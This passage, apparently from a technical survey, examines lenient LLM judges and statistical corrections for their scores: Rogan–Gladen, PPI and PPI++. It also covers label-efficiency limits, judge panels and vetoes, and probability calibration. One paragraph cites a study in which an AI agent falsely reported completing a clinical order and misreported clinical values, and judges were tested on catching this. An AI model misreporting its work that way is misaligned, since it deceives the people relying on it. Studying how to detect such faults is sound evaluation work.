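With the two statements, models that lacked the knowledge did not lean consistently in either direction, so ignorance alone does not make a model accept a claim. An answer under judgement often comes with working or an explanation, which may make an uncertain judge more likely to accept it. Song and colleagues did not test this, but Elasky and colleagues found that one-sided arguments made judges of puzzle answers more lenient.

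### Separating the word from the verdict

A judge can prefer the word "No" and still be lenient. Suppose leniency adds 1.5 to the logit of whichever word means "accept", and a separate preference adds 0.5 to "No". If the question is "Is this answer correct?", the judge leans towards accepting by 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. If the question is "Is this answer wrong?", the judge accepts by saying "No", so the lean is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. If the permitted replies are "correct" and "incorrect", the preference for "No" may have no effect.

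For many recent judges, the preference for a word looks too small to explain their leniency. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 judges opposite versions of the same question, such as whether an answer was truthful and whether it was not truthful, and had them reason before replying. GPT-5-mini contradicted itself in 5.7% of cases on average, and Llama 3.2 1B in 66%. Whatever the wording, Llama models leaned towards agreeing and GPT models towards rejecting, but the lean was under 4 percentage points for every judge except Qwen 2.5 3B, which leaned 18 points towards "no". GPT-4o leaned 0.6 points towards rejecting. In Sun and colleagues' test of computer-use judges, however, GPT-4o accepted about 59% of the recordings when 43% were successes, an excess of 16 points. The comparison is only rough because the tasks and prompts differ, and Hwang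 and colleagues centred their scores on an average.

A judge may also tend to affirm whatever the question proposes, whichever word that takes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated this tendency from word preference by asking ten models whether they approved or opposed a course of action in moral dilemmas. The study varied the order of the options and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. On a scale from −1 to +1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a strong preference for the word "no" (−0.70) but no measurable preference for rejecting the proposal. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had almost no preference for either word (−0.03), but with neutral labels it favoured the affirmative verdict (+0.42). With more reasoning, that preference fell to +0.22.

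Such pulls were largest in dilemmas where the model was close to undecided, as the example with logits would predict. None of the dilemmas involved grading, but the same design would work for a judge. The researcher asks about each labelled answer twice, in separate conversations: "Is this answer correct?" and "Is this answer incorrect?" Both questions are then repeated with neutral letters, swapping the letters' meanings and order so that those preferences cancel out. Each cause predicts a different pattern:

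| The judge favours | "Is it correct?", yes or no | "Is it incorrect?", yes or no | "Is it correct?", letters | "Is it incorrect?", letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "Yes" | Accepts too many | Rejects too many | No lean | No lean |
| Affirming the question | Accepts too many | Rejects too many | Accepts too many | Rejects too many |
| Accepting answers | Accepts too many | Accepts too many | Accepts too many | Accepts too many |

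The yes-or-no results also give a rough estimate of size. If *a*₁ is the acceptance rate under "correct?" and *a*₂ the rate under "incorrect?", then

leniency = (*a*₁ + *a*₂)/2 − base rate

effect of the wording = (*a*₁ − *a*₂)/2.

A judge that accepts 80% of a balanced set under the first question and 70% under the second has a leniency of 25 points and a wording effect of 5 points.

The estimate fails if the judge misreads the reversed question. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) reports that weaker evaluators often overlooked a negation in an instruction. Gemma probably made this mistake in the acquiescence study. When asked whether it disagreed that a sentence defined a term, it answered "yes" for 76% of the definitions and 36% of the other sentences, as if the question had been whether it agreed. Some of the surplus "yes" replies in the earlier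 table may have the same cause. This mistake can be detected by calculating recall and specificity separately for each wording. If Youden's J is positive for "correct?" and negative for "incorrect?", the judge has probably missed the negation.

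## Can the scores of a biased judge be corrected?

A researcher who knows a judge's recall and specificity can use the share of answers it accepted to estimate the share that were correct. This corrects an answering model's overall score but doesn't change the individual verdicts. The method requires human labels, fails when the judge accepts nearly everything, and can make scores worse if the judge's error rates differ between answering models.

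### Working back from the reported score

As shown earlier, the score a judge reports depends on the true score as follows:

reported score = J × true score + (1 − specificity)

Subtracting the last term from both sides and dividing by J, which is recall + specificity − 1, gives

true score = (reported score + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to language models used as judges.

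If the example judge, with a recall of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25, gives a model a score of 89.7%, the corrected score is (0.897 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.147 / 0.21, or 70%.

A small error in the specificity estimate changes the corrected score a lot. If the researcher estimates specificity at 0.20, the formula gives 0.097 / 0.16, or about 61%. Errors of this size are normal. Even with 200 incorrect answers in the test, the interval for the example judge's specificity runs from 0.195 to 0.314, which puts the corrected score anywhere from 59% to 77%.

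The correction is this sensitive because it divides by J, which magnifies every error in the numerator. For a judge that accepts everything, the formula becomes 0 / 0, so no correction is possible. Qwen3-VL-30B came close to this on the hard recordings of computer-using agents, where its J was 0.003. At that value, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the reported score would move the corrected score by 33 points.

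The formula can also produce scores below 0% or above 100%. If the example judge accepted 74% of a model's answers, the corrected score would be about −5%. Lee and colleagues replace such scores with 0% or 100%, but a score outside the range may mean that the sample was too small or that the judge's error rates were wrong for these answers.

### When a lenient judge understates a score

A reported score equals the true score when false acceptances and false rejections cancel out:

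(1 − true score) × (1 − specificity) = true score × (1 − recall)

The judge's score equals the true score when the true score is (1 − specificity) / (2 − recall − specificity). The judge overstates scores below this point and understates scores above it. In the guessing model of Thakur and colleagues, this point equals P_plus, the probability that the judge outputs "correct" when it guesses.

The example judge's crossing point is about 95%, so it overstates the scores of nearly all models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least lenient judge of feedback on student programs, had a crossing point of about 74%. It accepted almost half of the invalid feedback, yet its error rates imply that it would report a score of only 81% when 92.5% of the feedback is valid.

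### How uncertain is a corrected score?

A corrected score is uncertain both because the judge has marked a limited number of answers and because its recall and specificity are estimates. Those estimates come from a calibration set, a collection of answers with trusted human labels. Lee and colleagues combine these sources of uncertainty in one formula:

variance = [R(1 − R)/n + (1 − T)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + T² × recall × (1 − recall)/m₁] / J²

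Here R is the reported score, T is the corrected score and n is the number of newly judged answers. The calibration set contains m₀ incorrect and m₁ correct answers. The 95% interval is roughly T plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance. Lee and colleagues also add a few imaginary successes and failures to the counts, which makes the interval more reliable for small samples.

If the example judge accepts 89.7% of 1,000 new answers, and the calibration set has 600 correct and 200 incorrect answers, the corrected score is 70%, with an interval from about 57% to 83%. A researcher who ignored the judge's errors would report the wrong score, 89.7%, with a margin of only 2 points. Running the judge on more new answers would narrow the corrected interval, but could not reduce its margin below about 10 points.

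Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulations of a judge with a recall of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 judged answers and 200 calibration labels. At all 21 true scores they tried, the corrected interval contained the true score close to 95% of the time. The interval around the raw score almost never contained it, except at a few true scores.

They also give a rule for dividing the labels between incorrect and correct answers. The researcher labels a small pilot set, such as ten answers of each kind, and then aims for

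m₀ / m₁ = (1/R − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − recall)].

For the simulated judge and a reported score of 50%, 200 labels would cover about 127 incorrect answers and 73 correct ones. The allocation rule assumes that recall and specificity are both close to 1, which is untrue of a very lenient judge. For the example judge, the rule assigns a third of the labels to incorrect answers, whereas assigning almost half would minimise the variance. Using the rule would lengthen the interval by only about 5%.

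A bigger problem, as in testing a judge, is how many answers people must label to find enough incorrect ones.

### Are the labels better spent on the new model?

A researcher could skip the judge and have people label a sample of the new model's answers. If the true score is 70%, 800 labels would give a margin of error of about 3 points. Correcting the example judge's scores with 800 calibration labels leaves a margin of 10 points, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. Labeling about 80 of the new model's answers would be just as precise.

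Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels. If the judge's recall and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.854, and the true score must not be too close to 0% or 100%. If both are 0.9, the corrected judge is more precise when the true score is between 17% and 83%.

None of the seven judges tested met the condition on human votes from Chatbot Arena, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences, GPT-4.1-mini met it. Whether a judge is good enough therefore depends on the task. A judge may do better when an answer is plainly right or wrong than when it has to predict a preference.

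The correction can make a ranking worse even when it removes bias. Lee and colleagues ranked six models by their win rates on Chatbot Arena, using 100 random splits of the data into calibration and test sets. The table shows how often each method reproduced the exact ranking from human votes.

| Judge | Data used for calibration | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
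| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw scores already gave nearly the right order, so with a small calibration set the correction mostly added noise.

### Moving the pass mark instead

Sometimes a researcher only needs to know whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. For this case, *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit instead of correcting the judge's score. If the highest acceptable failure rate is *a*, the corresponding rejection rate for the judge is (1 − recall) + J × *a*.

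For the example judge, a 25% limit on wrong answers becomes a limit of 0.04 + 0.21 × 0.25, or 9.25%, on the raw rejection rate. Comparing the raw rejection rate with 25% would be a serious mistake, because this judge would reject only about 25% of the answers from a model that was always wrong.

Feng and colleagues then lower the pass mark further to allow for uncertainty about the judge, so that the chance of passing an unacceptable model is at most a chosen level, such as 5%. Suppose the example judge marks 10,000 answers, and people label 100 others, finding 25 incorrect. Their formula then gives a pass mark of about 4.7%. The judge rejects 4% of correct answers, so even a perfect model would barely pass.

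A model would need a true failure rate of about 3% to have an even chance of passing. That rate could be as high as 23% if the researcher knew the judge's recall and specificity exactly, or 18% if the researcher used only the 100 human labels. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate the judge's error rates the "Oracle Gap", and it affected every practical method they compared.

### Prediction-powered inference

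The main alternative to the Rogan–Gladen correction is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. People label a random sample of the new model's answers, and the judge marks both the sample and the remaining answers. The researcher then subtracts the judge's average error on the sample:

PPI estimate = acceptance rate on the rest − (acceptance rate on the sample − share of the sample that is correct)

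Suppose people label 100 answers and find 73 correct, while the judge accepts 92 of the 100. The judge overstates the score by 19 percentage points. If it accepts 89.7% of the remaining answers, the PPI estimate is 89.7% minus 19 points, or 70.7%.

A tuned version, PPI++, decides how much weight to give the judge:

PPI++ estimate = share of the sample that is correct + λ × (acceptance rate on the rest − acceptance rate on the sample)

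With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it doesn't use the judge's verdicts. The researcher chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance. For the example judge and a true score of 70%, the best λ is about 0.48 when there are many unlabelled answers. The estimate becomes 73% + 0.48 × (89.7% − 92%), or 71.9%. It moves down because the judge accepted slightly more of the sample than of the rest, which suggests that the sample was slightly better than average.

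PPI++ does not divide by J. As J approaches zero, so does λ, the weight it gives the judge's scores, and the estimate comes to depend only on the human labels. A judge that accepts every answer therefore neither improves the estimate nor makes it worse.

### How the two methods compare

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples, PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction for any imperfect judge that beats guessing. PPI++ has an even smaller variance, the lowest of any method under their assumptions. In their simulations, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++ for a judge with recall and specificity of 0.6.

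Another test of the methods used human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The calibration set was a random 10% of the votes. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 with PPI and 27 to 30 with PPI++.

Even in the best of these results, the judges seem to have added almost no precision. The calibration samples contained about 41 to 49 votes, and by the textbook formula, that many human votes alone would give an interval of roughly 23 to 26 points.

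The next table shows how many human labels alone would match the precision of 100 human labels combined with unlimited verdicts from a judge. The numbers are calculated with the variance formulas of Chen and colleagues. In each case, the 100 labels cover a random sample of the new model's own answers.

| Judge | Recall | Specificity | True score | Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example judge | 0.96 | 0.25 | 70% | 11 | 111 |
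| Simulated judge of Lee and colleagues | 0.90 | 0.70 | 50% | 60 | 160 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on computer use | 0.911 | 0.889 | 43% | 172 | 272 |

PPI++ always does as well as the Rogan–Gladen correction would with exactly 100 more labels. The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, whereas PPI++ also uses them as direct evidence about the answering model. A researcher who has a random sample of labelled answers from the new model should therefore use PPI++.

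The Rogan–Gladen correction has an advantage over PPI when the labeled answers come from an older model. Suppose the example judge was calibrated on an older model's answers, 92.5% of which were correct. It accepted 94.4% of them, so it overstated the score by 1.9 points. If a new model has a true score of 70% and the judge gives it 89.7%, PPI with the old labels subtracts those 1.9 points and returns 87.8%. Rogan–Gladen returns 70% if the judge's recall and specificity have not changed.

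Lee and colleagues found the same contrast in a simulation. They fixed the new model's true score at 50% and varied the share of correct answers in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen correction stayed unbiased, while PPI did not. The simulation kept the judge's recall and specificity fixed, so this result does not extend to changes in how difficult the errors are to catch.

### How many human labels can a judge save?

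There is a limit to what any such method can achieve. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, define the saving as the factor by which a judge multiplies the value of the human labels. They prove that for yes-or-no scores, this factor is at most

1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. The bound covers every unbiased method that relies only on the labels and verdicts and ignores the content of the questions.

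Suppose also that the judge is right about at least half of the answers, but no more often than the answering model is. Then ρ² is at most 0.5 and the factor is at most 2, so the judge can replace at most half of the human labels, however many answers it marks. These conditions usually hold when developers evaluate a new model that is better than any available judge, unless judging the answers is much easier than producing them.

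As the table shows, the Rogan–Gladen correction beats human labels alone only when PPI++ more than doubles the value of those labels. So whenever the limit of 2 applies, a researcher evaluating one model would do better to ignore the judge and use the human labels alone.

Dorner and colleagues measured the factor on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, using a judge's own answers as the answer key. It stayed below 2 except when strong judges marked Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. It was also below 2 on MT-Bench. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts raised the factor somewhat, to slightly above 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged the weaker Llama 3 70B.

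A judge that often agrees with the true labels does not necessarily reduce the number of true labels a researcher needs. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge's verdicts can be uncorrelated with the truth at any agreement rate from 50% up to, but not including, 100%. For example, if 95% of the answers are correct, a judge that accepts 95% of answers at random agrees with more than 90% of the labels, but its verdicts give no information about which answers are correct.

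They also show how a judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and several models correctly answer every question the judge gets right, plus some it gets wrong. Each additional correct answer differs from the judge's own, so the judge marks it wrong, and the more accurate models get lower scores.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) concludes that ranking LLMs still requires collecting human votes, even with a highly accurate judge, because human preferences are noisy.

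### Learning the judges' errors from several models

Jain and colleagues spread the cost of labelling over many answering models. They had a table of 196 acceptance rates, one for each pairing of their 14 judges and 14 answering models. For answering model *i* and judge *j*, they assumed that

acceptance rate = gᵢ × recallⱼ + (1 − gᵢ) × (1 − specificityⱼ),

where gᵢ is the model's true score. This is the same equation that underlies Rogan–Gladen, but here a computer searches for the 14 true scores, 14 recalls and 14 specificities that best fit the whole table.

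The true scores can't be determined from the table alone, because lower true scores and more lenient judges could produce the same predicted acceptance rates. Jain and colleagues therefore added a penalty for estimates that differ from human-labelled results. They weighted errors in specificity ten times as heavily as errors in recall, and errors in the true scores twice as heavily as errors in recall.

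The researchers calibrated on some of the six models that had human labels and predicted the true scores of the others, trying every possible combination. With no labelled models, the largest error in a predicted score averaged 15.8 percentage points. With one, it fell to about the level of the best method of combining the judges' votes, and with five it fell to 1.2 points.

The fall from 15.8 to 1.2 overstates the effect of the extra labels. The first figure is the largest of six errors, while the second is the error for a single model, because the other five were used for calibration. The six true scores were also similar, with five of them between 92.8% and 95.4%. Predicting each score from the average of the other five, without any judge, would give an average error of 2.3 points, only about one point worse than the regression.

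The regression also needs roughly 5,000 labelled pieces of feedback at the start, from five fully labelled models. Labelling about 290 pieces of the new model's own feedback instead would give an average error of about 1.2 points. The regression therefore saves work only if researchers reuse its labels for many new models.

### Do recall and specificity carry over to a new model?

Reusing labels is safe only if the judge treats the new model's answers the same way it treated the earlier answers. Jain and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and Lee and colleagues list it among the limitations of their method. Evidence that judges catch fewer errors from stronger models suggests that this assumption often fails.

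In the earlier example based on Zhou and colleagues' results, the judge had lower specificity on the stronger model's answers, which made a true gap of 20 points appear as 28. If a researcher calibrated that judge on the weaker model and used the result to correct both scores, the corrected scores would be 50% and 94%, a gap of 44 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives a formula for this error:

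error in corrected score = [T × change in recall − (1 − T) × change in specificity] / J

T is the new model's true score, each change is the new model's rate minus the old model's, and J comes from the old model. A low J magnifies even small changes.

Fiedler then tested the assumption on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The answering models were Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and the judges were Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration. The table gives the estimated difference between the models in percentage points, and a positive number means that Gemma 3 was better. "Shared" means that the judge's recall and specificity were estimated only from Qwen's answers. "Separate" means that each model had its own calibration labels, which required twice as many labels. PPI++ used as many labels in total as the shared correction.

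| Subject | Judge | True difference | Raw scores | Rogan–Gladen, shared | Rogan–Gladen, separate | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| | Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| | Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |
| Law | Mistral Large | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | −13.0 | +1.1 |
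| | Gemma 4 31B | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 | −5.6 | +1.0 |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | −7.3 | +4.4 |
| | Gemma 4 31B | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 | +2.3 | +5.5 |

The shared correction was further from the truth than the raw scores in all eight comparisons. Its average error was about 15 points, compared with 7 for the raw scores and 4 for PPI++. When two models share one set of error rates, the Rogan–Gladen correction divides the raw difference by J, so a difference with the wrong sign keeps that sign and gets larger. In biology, the intervals for the shared correction were entirely below zero for both judges, so a researcher would have confidently concluded that the worse model was better.

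In biology, the main cause was a difference in recall between Qwen's and Gemma's answers. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, while it rejected 40% of Qwen's wrong answers and 35% of Gemma's. The other judge also accepted 74.6% of Gemma's correct answers.

The design of the test may have made this difference unusually large. The judges saw each model's reasoning without the final answer letter and had to decide whether the reasoning was enough to reach the right answer. A model that gave correct answers with brief explanations would have been at a disadvantage. Judges that see the complete answer may treat models more evenly.

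PPI++ was also wrong in biology, where it overstated Gemma's lead by about 10 points. Its estimates are correct on average if the labelled answers are a random sample, so the most likely explanation is that this sample was unrepresentative. Fiedler divided the questions at random only once for each subject.

Checking whether J differs between the two models gives some warning that a shared correction may mislead, but it can miss cases. In biology, J was clearly lower for Gemma than for Qwen with both judges. In mathematics, the differences in J were small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction turned a near tie into an apparent lead for Qwen, and the intervals for that lead excluded zero. Fiedler recommends reporting recall, specificity and J for each model, with intervals, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models.

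Switching to PPI++ does not solve the problem if the labels still come from another model. Fiedler proves that the only value of λ that removes the bias in that case is 1/J, which turns PPI++ into the Rogan–Gladen correction.

If researchers know why the judge treats the models differently, they may be able to adjust for it. Lee and colleagues suggest dividing answers into groups, such as short and long ones, estimating recall and specificity within each group, and averaging the corrected scores. Grouping by length would help if the judge was more lenient towards long answers and the new model wrote more of them, but not if the new model's errors were subtler than the old model's at every length. Each group would also need enough incorrect answers to estimate specificity.

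## Can a judge be made to reject more wrong answers?

Almost any change that makes a judge stricter will raise its specificity, and most will also lower its recall. A change improves discrimination only if it raises specificity more than a higher threshold would at the same recall. Researchers need recall and specificity from before and after the change to check this, but few experiments report all four numbers.

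### Majority votes and vetoes

Jain and colleagues tried two ways of combining 14 judges' verdicts on feedback for student programs. A majority vote accepted an item if at least eight judges called it valid, and a "minority veto" rejected an item if at least four called it invalid. Specificity was 19.2% with the majority vote and 30.9% with the veto, which had a recall of 95.5%.

A majority vote makes the judges' usual verdict even more common. If each judge catches only a quarter of the wrong answers, on average 3.5 of 14 will object to one, and seven will rarely do so. The table compares the real panel with 14 imaginary judges that each match the example judge (recall 0.96, specificity 0.25) and make their errors independently. The real panel's bottom row comes from the shares of valid and invalid items that all 14 judges accepted.

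| Objections needed to reject | Recall, independent judges | Specificity, independent judges | Recall, real panel | Specificity, real panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (majority vote) | 1.00 | 0.04 | – | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.98 | at least 0.58 | 0.74 |

Lowering the number of objections needed to reject an answer makes a panel stricter, but the panel gets better at telling correct answers from wrong ones only if its judges notice different errors. With independent judges, requiring two objections would reject 90% of the wrong answers and keep 89% of the correct ones. The real panel's specificity can't exceed 74% at any threshold, because 26% of the invalid items got past all 14 judges.

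The four-vote veto was not clearly better than the strictest single judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The veto had a slightly higher d′ (1.20 against 1.07) but a lower J (0.26 against 0.37).

The veto estimated the answering models' scores more accurately than the majority vote did. After Jain and colleagues repaired missing verdicts, the veto's largest error was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the majority vote. On the unrepaired data, the largest errors were 4.4 and 14.8 points. The gap was wider there because a missing verdict counts against an item only under the majority rule.

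This accuracy depends partly on the base rate. With the veto's recall and specificity, false acceptances and false rejections cancel out when a model's true score is about 94%, and five of the six labelled models scored between 92.8% and 95.4%. A model with a true score of 50% would be estimated at about 82%. Jain and colleagues also needed human labels to find that four was the best number of objections.

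### Why extra judges add so little

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measures how far judges' errors overlap. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then *k* judges are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent ones. The nine judges in the study had a φ of 0.391, so they were worth 2.18. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item. In about half of those shared mistakes, the judges had wrongly chosen the label "contradiction", which was correct for only 16.5% of the items. They shared a label bias as well as blind spots.

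Using a variety of judges helps less than one might hope. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which mostly concerns choices between two answers, estimates that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and finds that differences in model family, prompt style and training seed did not remove their shared errors. Choosing a judge from a different family than the model being judged can still reduce the leniency judges show towards models in their own family.

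*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* shows that a majority vote of six judges catches more of some errors than the average judge does, and fewer of others. When an AI agent falsely reported that it had completed an order, the judges caught 80% of the faults on average and the majority vote caught 90%. When the agent misreported a clinical value, the judges caught 49% on average but the majority vote caught only 35%. Overall, combining the judges raised discrimination from 0.81 for the best single judge to about 0.85.

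Adding a rule-based program to the majority vote raised the share of faults caught from 87% to 97%. The program caught every skipped laboratory check but missed every wrong clinical code, which the judges usually caught. The program's false alarm rate is unknown because the study used it to select the correct records.

### When most alarms are false

In *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, Rohlfs and colleagues describe the opposite problem at MagicSchool. The company's 21 judges look for rare failures in the output of its teaching tools, such as a false claim or a reply that ignores a student's distress. An alarm amounts to a verdict of "incorrect", so a false alarm is a false rejection. When a second model re-examined 140,000 alarms from six months of use, it did not confirm 94% of them.

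The MagicSchool team made three changes:

- For most of the judges, the same model now marks each output three to five times, and the system raises an alarm only if every run fails it. The first pass ends the process, which keeps the cost close to that of a single run.
- The team chose the best model for each judge separately.
- It rewrote most of the judges' instructions, for example to require an unambiguous failure or one that dominates the reply.

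For example, the sycophancy judge originally flagged any reply with three phrases of praise close together, including warm replies that also corrected the student's work. Its rewritten instructions require at least five phrases of praise, and the praise must visibly take the place of teaching.

On 2,482 artificial test cases, alarms fell from 4,002 to 88, while genuine alarms rose from 24 to 43. Requiring unanimity can't explain that rise, because it only removes alarms. Either the new instructions and models caught failures that the old ones missed, or the difference comes from the audits, which used different methods before and after. The team also tuned the judges on these same cases, so the improvement may be smaller on new cases.

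Repeating the judgement accounted for only part of the improvement. For three judges, going from one run to three cut alarms by about 40%. If a judge fails a sound output on 10% of independent runs, requiring three failures would cut those alarms by 99%. Most of the alarms must therefore have come from outputs that the judge failed repeatedly. Rohlfs and colleagues credit the rewritten instructions with most of the improvement, although they did not test every change separately.

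### Choosing a voting rule

The number of objections needed to reject an answer should be low for a lenient panel and higher for one that raises too many false alarms. A majority vote can fail in both situations. *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026) tested ways of combining automatic checks of computer-generated layouts. Majority voting was the best or second-best method on 17 of 26 tasks, but the worst or second-worst on the four tasks where the checks accepted fewer than a third of the good layouts on average.

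When any one judge can veto an answer, adding judges eventually lowers recall too much. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) had juries of one to six models mark 492 queries, and a jury accepted a query only if every member did. Juries of four or five accepted few incorrect queries, but they also accepted fewer correct ones, because each extra member could veto them.

The best number of objections to require also depends on the share of answers that are wrong and how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose Jain and colleagues' panel marks 1,000 answers, 75 of them wrong. Requiring one objection instead of four would prevent about 32 false acceptances but could cause 347 extra false rejections. That is worthwhile only if a false acceptance does about 11 times as much harm as a false rejection. If half the answers were wrong, the same change would prevent about 215 false acceptances and cause at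 most 190 extra false rejections.

MagicSchool's rule suits analysts with little time to investigate alarms. Rohlfs and colleagues warn that it would not suit a filter that blocks harmful replies before users see them, because a single lenient run is enough to let a harmful reply through.

A researcher can also limit one kind of error in advance. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) caps the share of correct solutions that a judge may reject, then compares specificity under that cap. A method that exceeds the cap is replaced by one that accepts every answer, so a strict judge gets no credit for catching wrong answers if it also rejects too many correct ones. With a cap of 5%, single verdicts from gpt-oss-120b had a specificity of 54.4% on one test set and 0 on the other two.

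### Subtracting a preference for one word

If a judge favours the word "Yes", a researcher who can see its probabilities can estimate that preference and remove it. Three methods do this in different ways:

1. Contextual calibration replaces the answer with meaningless text, such as "N/A", and records the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The researcher divides the probabilities for each real answer by these figures and rescales them to add up to 1.
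2. Batch calibration uses a batch of real answers without labels. The researcher averages the logarithm of each word's probability across the batch, then subtracts that average from the word's score for each answer.
3. RBCorr, which Bhatt and Ivanova introduced in February 2026, also subtracts averages, but takes them from a small labelled set with equal numbers of each class.

Suppose a judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.98 and 0.90 for two correct answers, and 0.80 and 0.60 for two wrong ones. It accepts all four. The log probability averages −0.21 for "Yes" and −2.19 for "No" across the four answers, a gap of about 1.97. After RBCorr subtracts these averages, the judge accepts an answer only if the gap between that answer's original log probabilities is above 1.97. This requires a "Yes" probability above 0.88, so the judge now rejects both wrong answers and still accepts both correct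 ones.

If the judge gave "Yes" a probability of 0.70 when shown "N/A", contextual calibration would set the cut-off at 0.70. Batch calibration would set the same cut-off as RBCorr on a balanced batch. But if 92.5% of the batch consisted of correct answers like these two, the average gap would be 2.88 and the cut-off would be 0.95.

| Answer | Probability of "Yes" | No correction (cut-off 0.50) | Contextual (0.70) | RBCorr (0.88) | Batch, mostly correct answers (0.95) |
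|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.98 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Correct | 0.90 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Wrong | 0.80 | Accept | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Wrong | 0.60 | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject |

Batch calibration overcorrects here because an average over unlabelled answers can't distinguish a preference for "Yes" from a high share of correct answers. RBCorr avoids this by balancing the classes.

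When there are only two possible verdicts, all three methods just move the cut-off, so the AUC doesn't change. The next table gives the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on Bhatt and Ivanova's four sets of yes-or-no questions, calculated from their results.

| Version of the model | No correction | Contextual | Batch | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 69.5% | 78.8% | 82.8% | 83.5% |
| Instruction-tuned | 81.7% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% |

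Judges are normally instruction-tuned, so the smaller gain, for the instruction-tuned version, is more relevant. RBCorr cut that version's average gap between the share of "Yes" answers and the true 50% from 11 points to 1, but accuracy rose by only 2 points, so most of the errors remained after nearly all of the label bias was removed.

If the instruction-tuned model leaned towards "No" on the arithmetic questions, as the models generally did on yes-or-no questions, its results imply that RBCorr raised its recall from 0.63 to about 0.85 and lowered its specificity from 0.95 to about 0.85. Its d′ barely changed, from about 1.9 to 2.0. For a judge that leans towards "Yes", RBCorr should raise specificity and lower recall, but Bhatt and Ivanova did not test models as judges.

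RBCorr requires the probabilities of the verdict words, which many commercial providers hide. It also works poorly for a judge that reasons before giving a verdict, because the probability of its chosen verdict is often close to 1. About 100 labelled answers are usually enough, but they must be balanced between right and wrong answers. If only 7.5% of answers are wrong, finding 50 wrong ones means labelling about 670. A researcher with that many labels could instead choose a cut-off directly, based on how harmful each kind of error is.

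Corrections rarely carry over to a new model, prompt or dataset. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the improvement in both bias and accuracy. By that measure, 10% of transfers between models succeeded, as did 10% between prompts and 22% between datasets.

### Stricter instructions

Changing the prompt doesn't require access to the judge's probabilities, but it often moves the threshold in much the same way. Balancing the worked examples brought the video judge's acceptance rate back towards the human rate without clearly improving its d′.

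Vaugrante and Hagendorff found a similar trade-off with longer instructions. With a minimal prompt, false acceptances made up 81.3% of their ten judges' errors on average. With long, detailed instructions, the share fell to 52.4%, while accuracy hardly changed. At the average accuracy of 96.5%, a judge makes about 21 errors on the 600 answers, so the change is equivalent to going from 17 false acceptances and 4 false rejections to 11 and 10.

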